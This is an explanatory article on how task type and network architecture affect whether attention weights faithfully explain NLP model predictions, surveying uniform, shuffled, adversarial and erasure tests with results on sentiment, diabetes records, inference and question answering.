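# How task type and architecture change the faithfulness of attention weights

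## What attention weights are and how their faithfulness is tested

Attention is a component of many neural networks that process language. An attention layer receives one vector for each word of a text, multiplies each vector by a weight, and adds the results into a single vector that the rest of the network uses. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so they are easy to draw as a heat map over the text, with the heaviest words darkest, and tempting to interpret as showing what the model relied on. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) included such heat maps when it introduced attention to machine translation, and the practice spread to classifiers and question-answering systems.

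Some networks, however, hardly need learned attention weights. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) compares networks trained with ordinary attention to networks trained with every weight fixed at the same value. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews to sort into positive and negative, fixing the weights reduced accuracy from 90.7% to 89.9%. On Multi30k, a set of image captions to translate between English and German, it reduced quality from 31.3 to 20.9 BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation. When the weights were instead equalised after ordinary training, without retraining, the classifier lost 6.3 points and the translator lost 29.4 of its 31.3. A heat map of the weights would look equally convincing for either network. The two networks differ in what attention has to do for the task and in what else in the network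 can do the same job.

### The attention layer

An encoder first turns the T words of a text into T vectors, h₁ to h_T, one for each position. In most of the early experiments, the encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text forwards and backwards and joins its two running summaries at each word. The vector at position i can therefore contain information from the whole sentence, with most emphasis on word i and its neighbours. This blending is called context mixing. It makes attention heat maps harder to interpret, because they show each weight on a single word even though the weight applies to a vector that mixes information from several words.

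The layer then gives each position a score by comparing its vector with a query, q:

eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W hᵢ + U q)

Training sets the matrices W and U and the vector v. Bahdanau and colleagues used this additive form. The other common form uses the dot product of the query and the position vector, eᵢ = q·hᵢ / √m, where m is the number of components in each vector. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues divided by √m in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) because they suspected that large dot products stall training.

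A softmax turns the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

Because of the exponential, a position whose score is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight, so a handful of positions can easily take most of the total. The weighted sum of the position vectors is the context vector:

c = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

(Some papers on text classification use "context vector" for the learned query instead, which makes them confusing to read side by side.) Finally an output layer with parameters θ turns the context vector into a prediction:

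ŷ = σ(θ·c)

Here σ converts raw numbers into probabilities. In a simple classifier, all information reaches the label through c. The individual weights still may not be decisive, because a mixing encoder may have put the same information into many of the vectors in the sum. Other networks have an alternative path, a route by which information reaches the output without depending on the weights being examined. For instance, a translator's decoder also receives the word it has just produced.

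### Where the query comes from

These formulas stay nearly the same across tasks, but the query changes. A single-sequence task, such as sentiment or topic classification, has only one text, so there is nothing to compare it with. The query is then either a fixed vector, learned in training and used for every text, or absent, in which case the term U q drops out of the formula, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. In both cases, a position's score depends only on its own vector. Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019), in *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, describe attention without a query as emphasising whatever is inherently relevant to the task.

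A pair-sequence task requires relating two texts. In natural language inference, the task is to determine whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A separate encoder processes each text, and the final state of the hypothesis encoder, which summarizes the hypothesis, becomes the query for weighting the words of the premise. In question answering, a summary of the question is the query for weighting the words of the passage. The weights over the same premise or passage can therefore change when the hypothesis or question changes.

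In translation, the decoder, the part of the network that writes the translation, uses its current state as a new query to weight the encoded source sentence for each word it produces. This is called cross-attention. A 20-word source and a 22-word translation give 22 sets of 20 weights, which researchers usually draw as a grid. In one such grid from Bahdanau and colleagues, the English phrase "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", and the weights for "zone" concentrate on "Area", the third word of the English phrase.

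In self-attention the query is another token of the same text. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Each token takes its turn as the query against which the layer scores every position, and the result is a new vector for that token. The "self", as *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) explains, refers to the fact that the queries and the vectors they select among all come from the same input. Vaswani and colleagues built a whole architecture, the transformer, on this operation, and wrote it for all positions at once:

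Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q are the queries. The rows of K are the keys, which the layer scores the queries against, and d is the number of dimensions in a key. The rows of V are the values, which the layer adds up. Queries, keys and values are all learned transformations of the position vectors. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The encoder of the original transformer had six layers of eight heads, so it alone produces 48 grids of weights for each source sentence. Transformers use this operation for every kind of task. For natural language inference, Vashishth and colleagues joined the two sentences with a separator and gave them to BERT, a pre-trained transformer encoder, as one sequence, so that tokens in the hypothesis could attend to tokens in the premise. A transformer that translates also has cross-attention, in which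 the queries come from the decoder.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and necessity

In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether attention heat maps explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, claimed that standard attention weights do not, since in recurrent networks they agree poorly with other measures of importance and very different weights often produce the same output. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded from tests on text classifiers that the weights are only a noisy guide to which inputs matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test has to treat the weights as the product of a trained model, not as numbers independent of it.

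Attention weights are faithful to the degree that they reflect what the model's output depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation looks to people. In one review that Jain and Wallace examined, the trained model's weights pick out "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". That interpretation is plausible, but nobody can tell whether it is faithful by looking at the weights, because that depends on the network.

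Jacovi and Goldberg go further and rule out human judgement as evidence of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and not need the map. They also rule out success at helping users. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn when to trust it, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how it reached an answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats this sort of helpfulness as a separate quality, utility, and still describes faithfulness as measurable only through proxies, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly.

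The necessity of attention is measured by how far performance falls when equal, constant or shuffled weights replace the learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter made necessity a precondition for the debate, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This is sensible advice for choosing test cases, but as a definition it conflates necessity with faithfulness. A network may need its attention even though the weights are misleading, because the vector with the largest weight gets its content from another word. A network that could have managed without learned weights may also depend on them once it has them. The film-review classifier, for example, lost 0.8 points when it was retrained with the replacement weights and 6.3 without retraining.

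Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An interpretation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task. As a hypothetical example, they suggest that a method might be faithful for film-review sentiment but not for question answering. Vashishth and colleagues argued that attention is faithful for question answering but not for sentiment.

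### The tests

Most of the tests change the attention weights and check how much the output changes. Researchers measure the change in output with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1, and with two labels it equals the size of the change in either label's probability. They measure the difference between two sets of weights with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how one distribution differs from another) of each set from the mean of the two. It ranges from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets that put no weight on the same position.

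The uniform-weights test replaces every attention weight with 1/T, where T is the number of positions. Applied to a trained model only at run time, it tests whether that model depends on its learned weights. However, part of any drop in performance may occur because the averaged context vector is unlike those the output layer was trained on. Retraining with equal weights removes this problem because the rest of the network can adapt, but it also produces a different network. The retrained network's score shows whether the architecture needs learned weights to do the task, but not whether the original model's weights were faithful.

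**Random and permuted weights.** For random weights, Vashishth and colleagues drew a number between 0 and 1 for each position and rescaled the numbers to sum to 1. On a long text this resembles the uniform test, since almost no position can get more than about twice the average weight. The permutation test is harsher because it shuffles the trained model's own weights among the positions, so a peak of 0.6 keeps its size but moves to another position. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, left the vector at each position unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output.

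**Adversarial weights.** Jain and Wallace also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than a set amount, 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For the "waste of time" review they found a set that favoured the word "was" and left the prediction where it had been. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that such a search invents weights for one text at a time, weights that no trained attention layer need ever produce. They trained a complete second network instead, with the loss

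TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where b marks the original network, a marks its rival, and λ sets how hard training pushes the two sets of weights apart. They then checked whether each set of weights was any use to a simpler network that sees every word in isolation.

Serrano and Smith tested faithfulness by erasing attention weights. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. Without the rescaling, the context vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training. They did the same to a randomly chosen position and compared how much each erasure changed the output probabilities and whether it flipped the decision. In a longer version, they kept erasing from the top of the ranking until the decision changed, and counted how many positions that took. Because the erasure happens after the encoder has run, it tests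 the importance of position vectors. They acknowledge that this is a weaker test than one of the importance of words.

Rank correlation tests leave the attention weights unchanged. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the share of position pairs that they put in the same order and subtracting the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. Jain and Wallace compared the ranking by attention weight with two others. One used gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in each word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The other used leave-one-out, which deletes a word, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. They concede that neither ranking is a ground truth for the model, and that a long tail of unimportant words can lower tau because the order of those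 words is meaningless.

Two cautions apply to all of these tests. Deleting one item at a time assumes that each item contributes independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, and language constantly violates it, as in "not bad". Bastings and Filippova, and later Sun (2026), also warn that a drop may occur because the altered input is unlike the training data rather than because an important word is missing. A large effect can therefore have more than one explanation, and a small effect can too, for a different reason.

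### A worked example

Take the review "the film was dull" and an encoder that does no context mixing. Each word's vector has two numbers, one for positive evidence and one for negative: "the" is (0, 0), "film" is (1, 0), "was" is (0, 0) and "dull" is (0, 4). Suppose the scores are 0, 0.69, 0 and 1.79. Their exponentials are 1, 2, 1 and 6, which sum to 10, so the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. The context vector is

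c = 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 4) = (0.2, 2.4)

The output layer subtracts the negative-sentiment score from the positive-sentiment score, which gives −2.2. The sigmoid function converts this to a probability of 1/(1 + e^2.2) = 0.10 that the review is positive.

With equal weights, the context vector is (0.25, 1), the difference is −0.75 and the probability rises to 0.32. The label is still "negative", and the total variation distance is 0.22. One shuffle of the learned weights gives "the" 0.2, "film" 0.6, and "was" and "dull" 0.1 each. The context vector becomes (0.6, 0.4), the probability is 0.55 and the label flips. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learned and the shuffled weights is 0.16. Across all 24 orderings, the output changes by a median of 0.33, and four orderings flip the label.

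Leave-one-out agrees with the weights, so the heat map is a good guide for this network. If the other scores are unchanged, deleting "dull" moves the probability by 0.52, deleting "film" by 0.05, and deleting "the" or "was" by 0.02.

Next, the weights stay the same but the encoder mixes context, so every position picks up some of the negative sentiment about the film: "the" becomes (0, 2), "film" (1, 3), "was" (0, 2) and "dull" (0, 2.5).

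| Weights on the / film / was / dull | Probability of "positive", no mixing | Probability of "positive", with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Learned: 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Equal: 0.25 each | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled: 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Top position erased: 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.25 / 0 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

When the encoder mixes information between words, no alteration to the attention weights moves the output by more than 0.03. The prediction still depends on the word "dull". Deleting it before the encoder runs raises the probability back to 0.62, because the other three vectors then carry no negative information. The learned weights happen to favor "dull", but the prediction no longer depends on that. If training had put the 0.6 on "the" and the 0.1 on "dull", the probability would have been 0.11, and the heat map would have highlighted a word with no bearing on the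 prediction.

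## Text classification, where models do almost as well without learned attention

Much of the evidence against attention heat maps comes from text classifiers, which are also the models that lose the least accuracy when equal weights replace the learned ones. Vashishth and colleagues measured this loss on four datasets: sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), whole film reviews (IMDB), business and world news stories (AG News), and Yelp reviews, where the task is to predict the rating. The table shows the accuracy of a recurrent classifier with additive attention, and the change in percentage points under each alteration.

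| Dataset | Accuracy with learned weights | Retrained with equal weights | Equal weights at run time only | Shuffled weights at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4% | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7% | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4% | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7% | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |

They repeated the experiment on a hierarchical network, which weights the words within each sentence and then the sentences within each text. Retraining that network with equal weights slightly improved its accuracy on IMDB and AG News. Across both networks and all four datasets, retraining with equal weights cost 0.5 points on average, and equal weights at run time cost 3.9. (The text of the paper gives the average relative loss after retraining as 0.1%, but the figures in its own table imply about 0.6%. Either number is tiny beside the loss of about half on tasks that relate two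 texts.)

Wiegreffe and Pinter made the same comparison using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases that the classifier finds). Retraining with equal attention weights lowered F1 from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on newsgroup messages about baseball or hockey. They concluded that the two topic datasets, AG News and the newsgroup messages, were no use for settling whether attention explains anything, and dropped them from the rest of their study.

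So these tasks hardly require learned weights, although the trained IMDB and Yelp classifiers clearly depend on theirs. Text length may partly explain why the SST and AG News classifiers lose less accuracy when their weights are made equal at run time. The average SST sentence has 19 words and the average AG News story has 36, compared with 179 for an IMDB review, so equal weights dilute an informative word much more in an IMDB review. Accuracy also misses some changes, because a predicted probability can change a lot without changing the predicted label.

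### How a classifier manages without learned weights

Reviewers tend to express the same opinion several times. One IMDB review that Vashishth and colleagues examined calls the film terrible, the acting lame and the writing bad, and the model's prediction stayed the same after they shuffled the attention weights. An average over all the positions in such a review still contains plenty of negative evidence, while words like "the" and "since" add little evidence either way.

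The rest of the network can also adjust. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, separated two numbers that a simple classifier computes for each word. The polarity score, sⱼ = θ·hⱼ, is what the output layer would make of that word alone: positive for one label, negative for the other. The attention score, aⱼ = q·hⱼ / k, is the usual dot-product score, except that the experimenters choose the scaling factor k. The output depends on the weighted average of the polarity scores:

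θ·c = Σⱼ αⱼ sⱼ

A very large k makes the attention scores so similar that the weights are nearly equal. Sun and Lu trained classifiers with values of k from 0.001 to 10,000, feeding word vectors into the attention layer without an encoder. On IMDB, accuracy was 89.2% at k = 10 and 89.3% at k = 10,000. On the baseball and hockey messages it was 92.8% at both settings, but on SST it fell from 82.2% to 79.6%. When k was large, words strongly linked to one label acquired large polarity scores, so a plain average still had the correct sign. In effect, training encoded the importance of words in their vectors instead of in the attention weights. This probably also explains why equal weights reduce accuracy much less when the model is retrained with them than when they are imposed at run time.

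Very small values of k put nearly all the weight on a single position. With k = 0.001, a classifier that processed each word separately reached only 73.3% on IMDB, while one with an LSTM encoder reached 87.7%, almost as good as its best result at any setting. After an LSTM has mixed in context from the other words, a single position evidently contains most of what the classifier needs from a review. This would also explain why Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling the weights usually changed a classifier's output little, even when one position had more than three quarters of the total.

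The weights also matter less when there are few labels. With two labels, the prediction is a single number. For a typical IMDb review, that number is a weighted average of 179 others, as Wiegreffe and Pinter point out. Many different sets of weights give the same average.

A fixed query is limited because it has to serve every text and every label. In *Why and when should you pool?*, Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) replaced it with a query built from the text itself, by taking the largest value in each dimension across all the position vectors. With 2,000 training examples, this raised accuracy from 61.2% to 65.6% on Amazon reviews from 20 product categories, and from 54.2% to 57.0% on Yahoo answers about ten topics. It made little difference on IMDb, which has only two labels (82.8% and 82.5%). They suspect that one fixed query cannot pick out the words relevant to each of many labels.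 But their version also rescales the vectors before scoring them, so the gains may not come entirely from the new query.

### Is attention over one text only a gate?

Vashishth and colleagues offer a more theoretical explanation. They argue that attention in a single-sequence task is really a gate, a component that multiplies each part of a signal by a number between 0 and 1 to control how much gets through. A standard gating unit has the form

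output = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

where X is the input, ⊙ multiplies element by element and σ is the sigmoid function. To turn this into attention, let f leave the input unchanged, let g be the usual attention score, vᵀ tanh(WX + b), and replace the sigmoid with a softmax. The result is αᵢhᵢ at each position, which is what the attention layer adds up. In inference, question answering and translation, the score also depends on a second text or on the decoder's state, so they hold that the reduction fails there. They conclude that weights learned on a single text "cannot be interpreted as attention" and therefore don't reflect the reasoning behind the prediction.

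The algebra is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because a gate's settings are still informative about what got through. In a classifier with a linear output layer, position i contributes αᵢ(θ·hᵢ) to the result, so a position with almost no weight contributes almost nothing unless its polarity score, θ·hᵢ, is very large. The weight does not show the size or sign of that score, or which words supplied the information in hᵢ. These are good reasons to distrust a heat map of weights alone, and they apply to every kind of attention.

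In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer calls a film great and then says it is too bad that it isn't available on home video. The largest weights fall on "great", "too" and "bad". Vashishth and colleagues take this as a sign of gating, because the words point to opposite sentiments. But the output may well have depended on all three, with "great" raising it and "bad" lowering it. A faithful map that can't show whether a word raised or lowered the output should highlight all three.

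Attention is still a gate when a task includes a second text. An LSTM's gates also depend on two inputs, the current word and the network's previous state. In an inference task, unlike in classification, changing the hypothesis can change the weights over the premise. If the hypothesis stays fixed, those weights depend only on the premise, just as a classifier's weights depend only on the text it classifies.

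The swap of a sigmoid for a softmax also needs more scrutiny than it gets in the proof. A sigmoid gate sets each position independently, so it can open everywhere or close everywhere. A softmax divides a fixed total among the positions, even when a text contains no useful words. Sun and Lu found an example in SST, the three-word text "is this progress". All three words had negative attention scores, and "progress" took the largest weight only because its score was the least negative. A heat map would have made "progress" look decisive, although it is a neutral word that occurs about equally often in positive and negative sentences.

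Competition can also be an advantage when useful words are rare. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, studied an idealised text of L positions, each filled with random noise. Positive texts also contain a fixed signal at a few unpredictable positions. As L grows, a classifier that averages all the positions can reach zero error only if the signal's strength grows faster than √L, because averaging divides the signal by L but the noise only by √L. If the signal grows more slowly than √L, the classifier does no better than one that always picks the more common label.

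With softmax attention, a strength somewhat above √(2 log L) is enough. That is roughly the largest value that noise alone will produce among L positions, so a position with a stronger signal outscores all the rest, and the softmax can give it nearly all the weight. For a text of 1,858 words, √L is about 43 and √(2 log L) about 3.9. (Both are results for very long inputs, so the numbers only indicate the size of the gap.)

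Barnfield and colleagues then replaced the softmax with a gate, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and acts on each position separately. The advantage disappeared, and the classifier again needed a strength of order √L. However, their gate has no adjustable threshold, so about half of the noisy positions always score above zero and pass through. A gate that could learn a high threshold might do much better. Still, the theorem shows that an attention layer and a simple gate can differ greatly in what they detect, even with one text and a fixed query.

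### What the learned weights pick out

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether an LSTM classifier's learned attention weights were arbitrary by imposing them on a context-free network, which processes each word without access to its neighbours. Arbitrary weights would be useless to any other network. They imposed the weights during both training and testing, and for comparison they also trained the network with equal weights and with weights that it learned itself. Besides the film reviews, they used two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one for detecting diabetes and one for telling chronic from acute anemia. The table gives F1 scores.

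| | SST | IMDb | Anemia | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 19 | 179 | 2,188 | 1,858 |
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.831 | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.775 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.822 | 0.879 | 0.899 | 0.706 |
| Context-free, equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 | 0.873 | 0.404 |
| Context-free, its own learned weights | 0.817 | 0.888 | 0.920 | 0.699 |
| Context-free, weights from the LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.931 | 0.753 |

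The LSTM's weights helped on every dataset. On IMDb they raised the context-free network from 0.863 to 0.905, level with the LSTM itself. They were also better than the weights that the context-free network learned for itself. Weights from rival LSTMs, trained to give the same outputs with different attention, did badly as guides: 0.700 on IMDb and 0.592 on SST, both worse than equal weights. (Anemia was an exception, at 0.932. Wiegreffe and Pinter put this down partly to the rival's weights having stayed closer to the originals on that dataset.)

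This is good evidence that the weights are high on words that are informative on their own. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the LSTM's output may have depended on the same information arriving through other positions. The LSTM also processes the whole text before it sets the weights, so it could give more weight to positive words in reviews that it is going to label positive. The weights would then pass some information about the LSTM's prediction to the simpler network, and the test cannot separate that effect from the weights' accuracy in identifying important words.

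A text classifier can do without useful attention weights, but training can still produce them. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) propose that this happens in two stages. Early in training, the weights are nearly equal, and the network learns which words tend to occur with which label. Training then shifts weight towards those words because doing so reduces the error further.

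To check this, they trained one classifier normally and another with its attention weights frozen at equal values. For each position in the frozen classifier, they calculated the probability the correct label would get if that position had all the weight. On IMDB, the position with the largest weight in the normal classifier was among the frozen classifier's top 5% of positions by this probability in 53% of cases, against about 5% by chance. The figure was 39% on AG News and 20% on SST, where chance would give 8%. The agreement is far from complete, but it must come from associations between words and labels that both networks picked up, because the frozen classifier never had learned attention.

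Sun and Lu reach a similar conclusion from the equations for gradient descent, and they also show a case where it fails. Part of each training update raises the attention score of any word strongly linked to a label, whichever label it is. Another part pushes the scores of positive and negative words in opposite directions, and it matters more as the scaling factor k increases. At k = 10, both positive and negative words generally scored higher than neutral ones. At k = 100 on SST, positive words scored lower than neutral ones, so the weights were a poor guide to which words mattered. Accuracy was still 81.2%, only a point lower than before, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a classifier's attention heat map is reliable.

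Attention weights that look right to people aren't necessarily faithful either. Vashishth and colleagues showed annotators 100 IMDB reviews with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights, and asked whether the three words with the most weight were relevant to the prediction. The annotators said yes for 84% of the originals and 12% of the shuffled ones. Yet the classifier was right on 84% of the reviews with shuffled weights, compared with 91% of the others, so most of its correct predictions didn't need the original weights.

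### The diabetes records

On the diabetes task, retraining the LSTM with equal attention weights lowered F1 by 7 points, from 0.775 to 0.706, about three times the loss on IMDb. F1 fell this much even though the task has every feature that is supposed to make attention dispensable (one text, a fixed query and a choice between two labels). In the context-free network, replacing the LSTM's weights with equal ones lowered F1 by 35 points.

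Jain and Wallace, who were generally negative about attention, had already noticed that the diabetes dataset behaved differently. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed its output a great deal, and they struggled to find very different weights by adversarial search that left the output unchanged. Such weights were easy to find when the model predicted no diabetes. They conjecture that a few words in the record are near-certain signs of diabetes, and that the predicted probability drops sharply if those words get too little weight.

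A record without diabetes has no words that prove its absence. The softmax weights must still sum to one, but it makes little difference which words receive them. This fits what Wiegreffe and Pinter found when they retrained the same classifier from different random starting points and got quite different weights for the negative records. So the same model's weights can be worth examining when it predicts diabetes and close to meaningless when it does not.

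Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained rival networks whose attention weights differed from the originals by almost the maximum possible amount. F1 fell only from 0.902 to 0.888 on IMDb, but from 0.775 to 0.645 on diabetes.

The 7-point drop is not comparable with the half-point average that Vashishth and colleagues found, because only 319 of the 1,614 test records are positive, and F1 on a small class is more sensitive than accuracy on a balanced dataset. Length probably contributes as well, since a discharge summary is about ten times as long as a film review. But length cannot fully explain the drop, because the anemia records are longer still and lose only 3.9 points.

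Rank correlation would not have revealed the exception. Jain and Wallace report that Kendall's tau between attention weights and gradients averages 0.38 for positive diabetes records, 0.47 for negative ones and 0.37 for IMDB reviews. A diabetes record has nearly 2,000 words, so the many unimportant ones probably hide the few that matter.

It is still a conjecture that a few words carry the evidence in these records. Maini and colleagues ran a more direct test, though for another purpose. They compared an LSTM with learned attention to one that averages its position vectors, which amounts to weighting them equally. They then retrained both on texts padded at each end with enough random Wikipedia sentences to make 66% of the words irrelevant. The task, labels and fixed query stayed the same, and only the share of useful text changed.

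| Lead of learned attention over averaging, in points of accuracy | Original texts | Texts padded at both ends |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, 2,000 training examples | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| IMDb, 10,000 training examples | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Yahoo, 2,000 training examples | −2.4 | 2.0 |
| Yahoo, 10,000 training examples | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Amazon and Yelp reviews showed the same pattern with 2,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, the two methods did equally well on padded Yelp reviews, so enough data can sometimes make up for the dilution. Results varied by a point or two between training runs, which makes the smaller differences unreliable. But overall, as with the diabetes records and in the theory of Barnfield and colleagues, a classifier gained more from learned weights when the evidence occupied a small part of the text. Whether attention matters therefore depends on how concentrated the evidence is as well as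 on the number of texts in the input.

An encoder can spread evidence from one word to other positions, so attention weights can be unfaithful even when the label depends on a single word. Snell and colleagues built a toy task with sequences of 40 words, in which the label depended only on whether one keyword was present. They trained an LSTM on it with equal attention weights. At first, the keyword's position gave the strongest evidence for the label. After long training, the last position did, and the keyword's position was no better than average. Attention that favoured the last position would then work well for classification, but its heat map would highlight an irrelevant word.

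Something similar seems to happen in the diabetes records. With equal weights, the LSTM scores 0.706 and the context-free network 0.404, so the LSTM must recover much of the lost evidence in some other way. On IMDb, where the evidence is already spread out, the two models' scores differ by less than 2 points.

In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) tested attention weights on artificial datasets in which each input is an unordered set of items and only certain items, known in advance, determine the label. The weights often reflected which items mattered, but some models classified very well while their weights pointed to the wrong items, which the paper calls silent failures. To reduce this risk, they recommend combining the weights of several trained models. That should make it easier to find the items that matter for the task, though the combined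 weights may not be faithful to any one of the models.

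## Inference and question answering, where attention links two texts

In tasks that relate two texts, a network can lose half its accuracy or more when equal weights replace the learned ones. Vashishth and colleagues repeated their alterations on several such datasets. SNLI and MultiNLI contain sentence pairs for natural language inference, and MultiNLI covers more genres. Each CNN question pairs a news article with a sentence about it that is missing a name. The answer is an entity in the article, such as a person or place. bAbI consists of artificial stories with questions, such as "Where is Sandra?", that require one, two or three statements from the story to answer. The table shows the accuracy of a recurrent network with additive attention, and the change in percentage points under each alteration.

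| Dataset | Accuracy with learned weights | Retrained with equal weights | Equal weights at run time only | Shuffled weights at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 75.7% | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1% | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN | 63.4% | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one statement | 96.1% | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| bAbI, two statements | 95.8% | −47.4 | −60.4 | −68.3 |
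| bAbI, three statements | 92.8% | −48.4 | −62.1 | −66.7 |

After retraining with equal attention weights, the SNLI network scores 33.9% (75.7 − 41.8), which is about chance for three almost equally common labels. By Jain and Wallace's count of the test set, always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. Accuracy on MultiNLI falls to 34.5%. Retraining recovered nearly all of the film-review classifier's accuracy, but it leaves accuracy on inference at about chance.

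### The hypothesis has only one route

The reason is in the design of the network. Vashishth and colleagues use the additive attention layer over the premise, with the hypothesis as the query q. Written to show where q enters, the prediction is

ŷ = classifier(c), with c = Σᵢ αᵢ(q) hᵢ

The hypothesis can affect the prediction only through the attention weights, because a separate encoder produces the premise vectors hᵢ and the classifier receives only their weighted sum, c.

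If every weight is 1/T, then c is the plain average of the premise vectors and q has no effect. Given the premise "a man is asleep on a bench", the network has to return the same label for "a man is sleeping" and "a man is running". Training cannot fix this, because the classifier has no information about the hypothesis. The 41.8-point drop therefore comes from cutting the connection between the two sentences, and it would occur whether the original weights ranked the words of the premise well or badly.

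The question-answering networks have the same design, with the question as the query and the passage as the weighted text. (The paper describes these roles the other way round, apparently by mistake.) Here retraining with equal weights does help, because the passage narrows down the answer even without the question. The retrained networks get 32.6% on CNN and between 44% and 52% on bAbI, presumably by favouring entities that the article mentions often or places that come late in the story. When the weights are made equal only at run time, CNN accuracy is 7.5%, so retraining recovers 25 of the 56 points lost. Those 25 points were lost because the classifier was trained on sums dominated by a few vectors and then received an average of several hundred.

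### Networks with a second route

Many networks for these tasks don't rely on attention to connect the texts. Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, introduced an inference network whose hypothesis encoder starts from the final state of the premise encoder. Its own final state, h_N, therefore carries information about both sentences. The network uses h_N as the query for weighting the premise, and then uses it again:

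h* = tanh(Wᵖ r + Wˣ h_N)

Here r is the attention-weighted sum over the premise, Wᵖ and Wˣ are learned matrices, and the model computes the label from h*. If the attention weights were equal, r would no longer depend on the hypothesis, but h_N would still reach the output through the term Wˣ h_N.

Using h_N alone, without attention, the network scored 80.9% on SNLI. It scored 82.3% with attention and 83.5% with attention that used a fresh query for each word of the hypothesis. Rocktäschel and colleagues warned that readers should interpret the weights with care, because the network can get its answer from h_N.

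Vashishth and colleagues also tested a version of this network, and its accuracy fell from 78.1% to 33.9% when they retrained it with equal attention weights. Accuracy could hardly have fallen that far if the classifier had also received h_N, which alone is enough for about 81%. Their version evidently passed only the weighted sum to the classifier, as their description also implies. Leaving out the h_N term increased attention's contribution to accuracy from 1.4 points to 44.

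*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) later found an even smaller difference in accuracy between equal and learned attention weights. The experiment used a bidirectional LSTM that computes attention over each text separately. Its classifier receives the two context vectors, their absolute difference and their element-wise product. Equal weights turn the context vectors into plain averages, but the classifier can still compare them. Accuracy was 80.4% with equal weights and 80.7% with learned ones on SNLI, 65.9% and 66.7% on MultiNLI, and 82.9% and 83.0% on Quora question pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The SNLI and Quora differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

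| Network | What the classifier receives | SNLI with learned attention | SNLI without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vashishth and colleagues, separate encoders | Weighted sum over the premise | 75.7% | 33.9% (equal weights) |
| Vashishth and colleagues, linked encoders | Weighted sum over the premise | 78.1% | 33.9% (equal weights) |
| Rocktäschel and colleagues | Weighted sum over the premise, and h_N | 82.3% | 80.9% (no attention layer) |
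| Neely and colleagues | Weighted sums over both texts, and comparisons of them | 80.7% | 80.4% (equal weights) |

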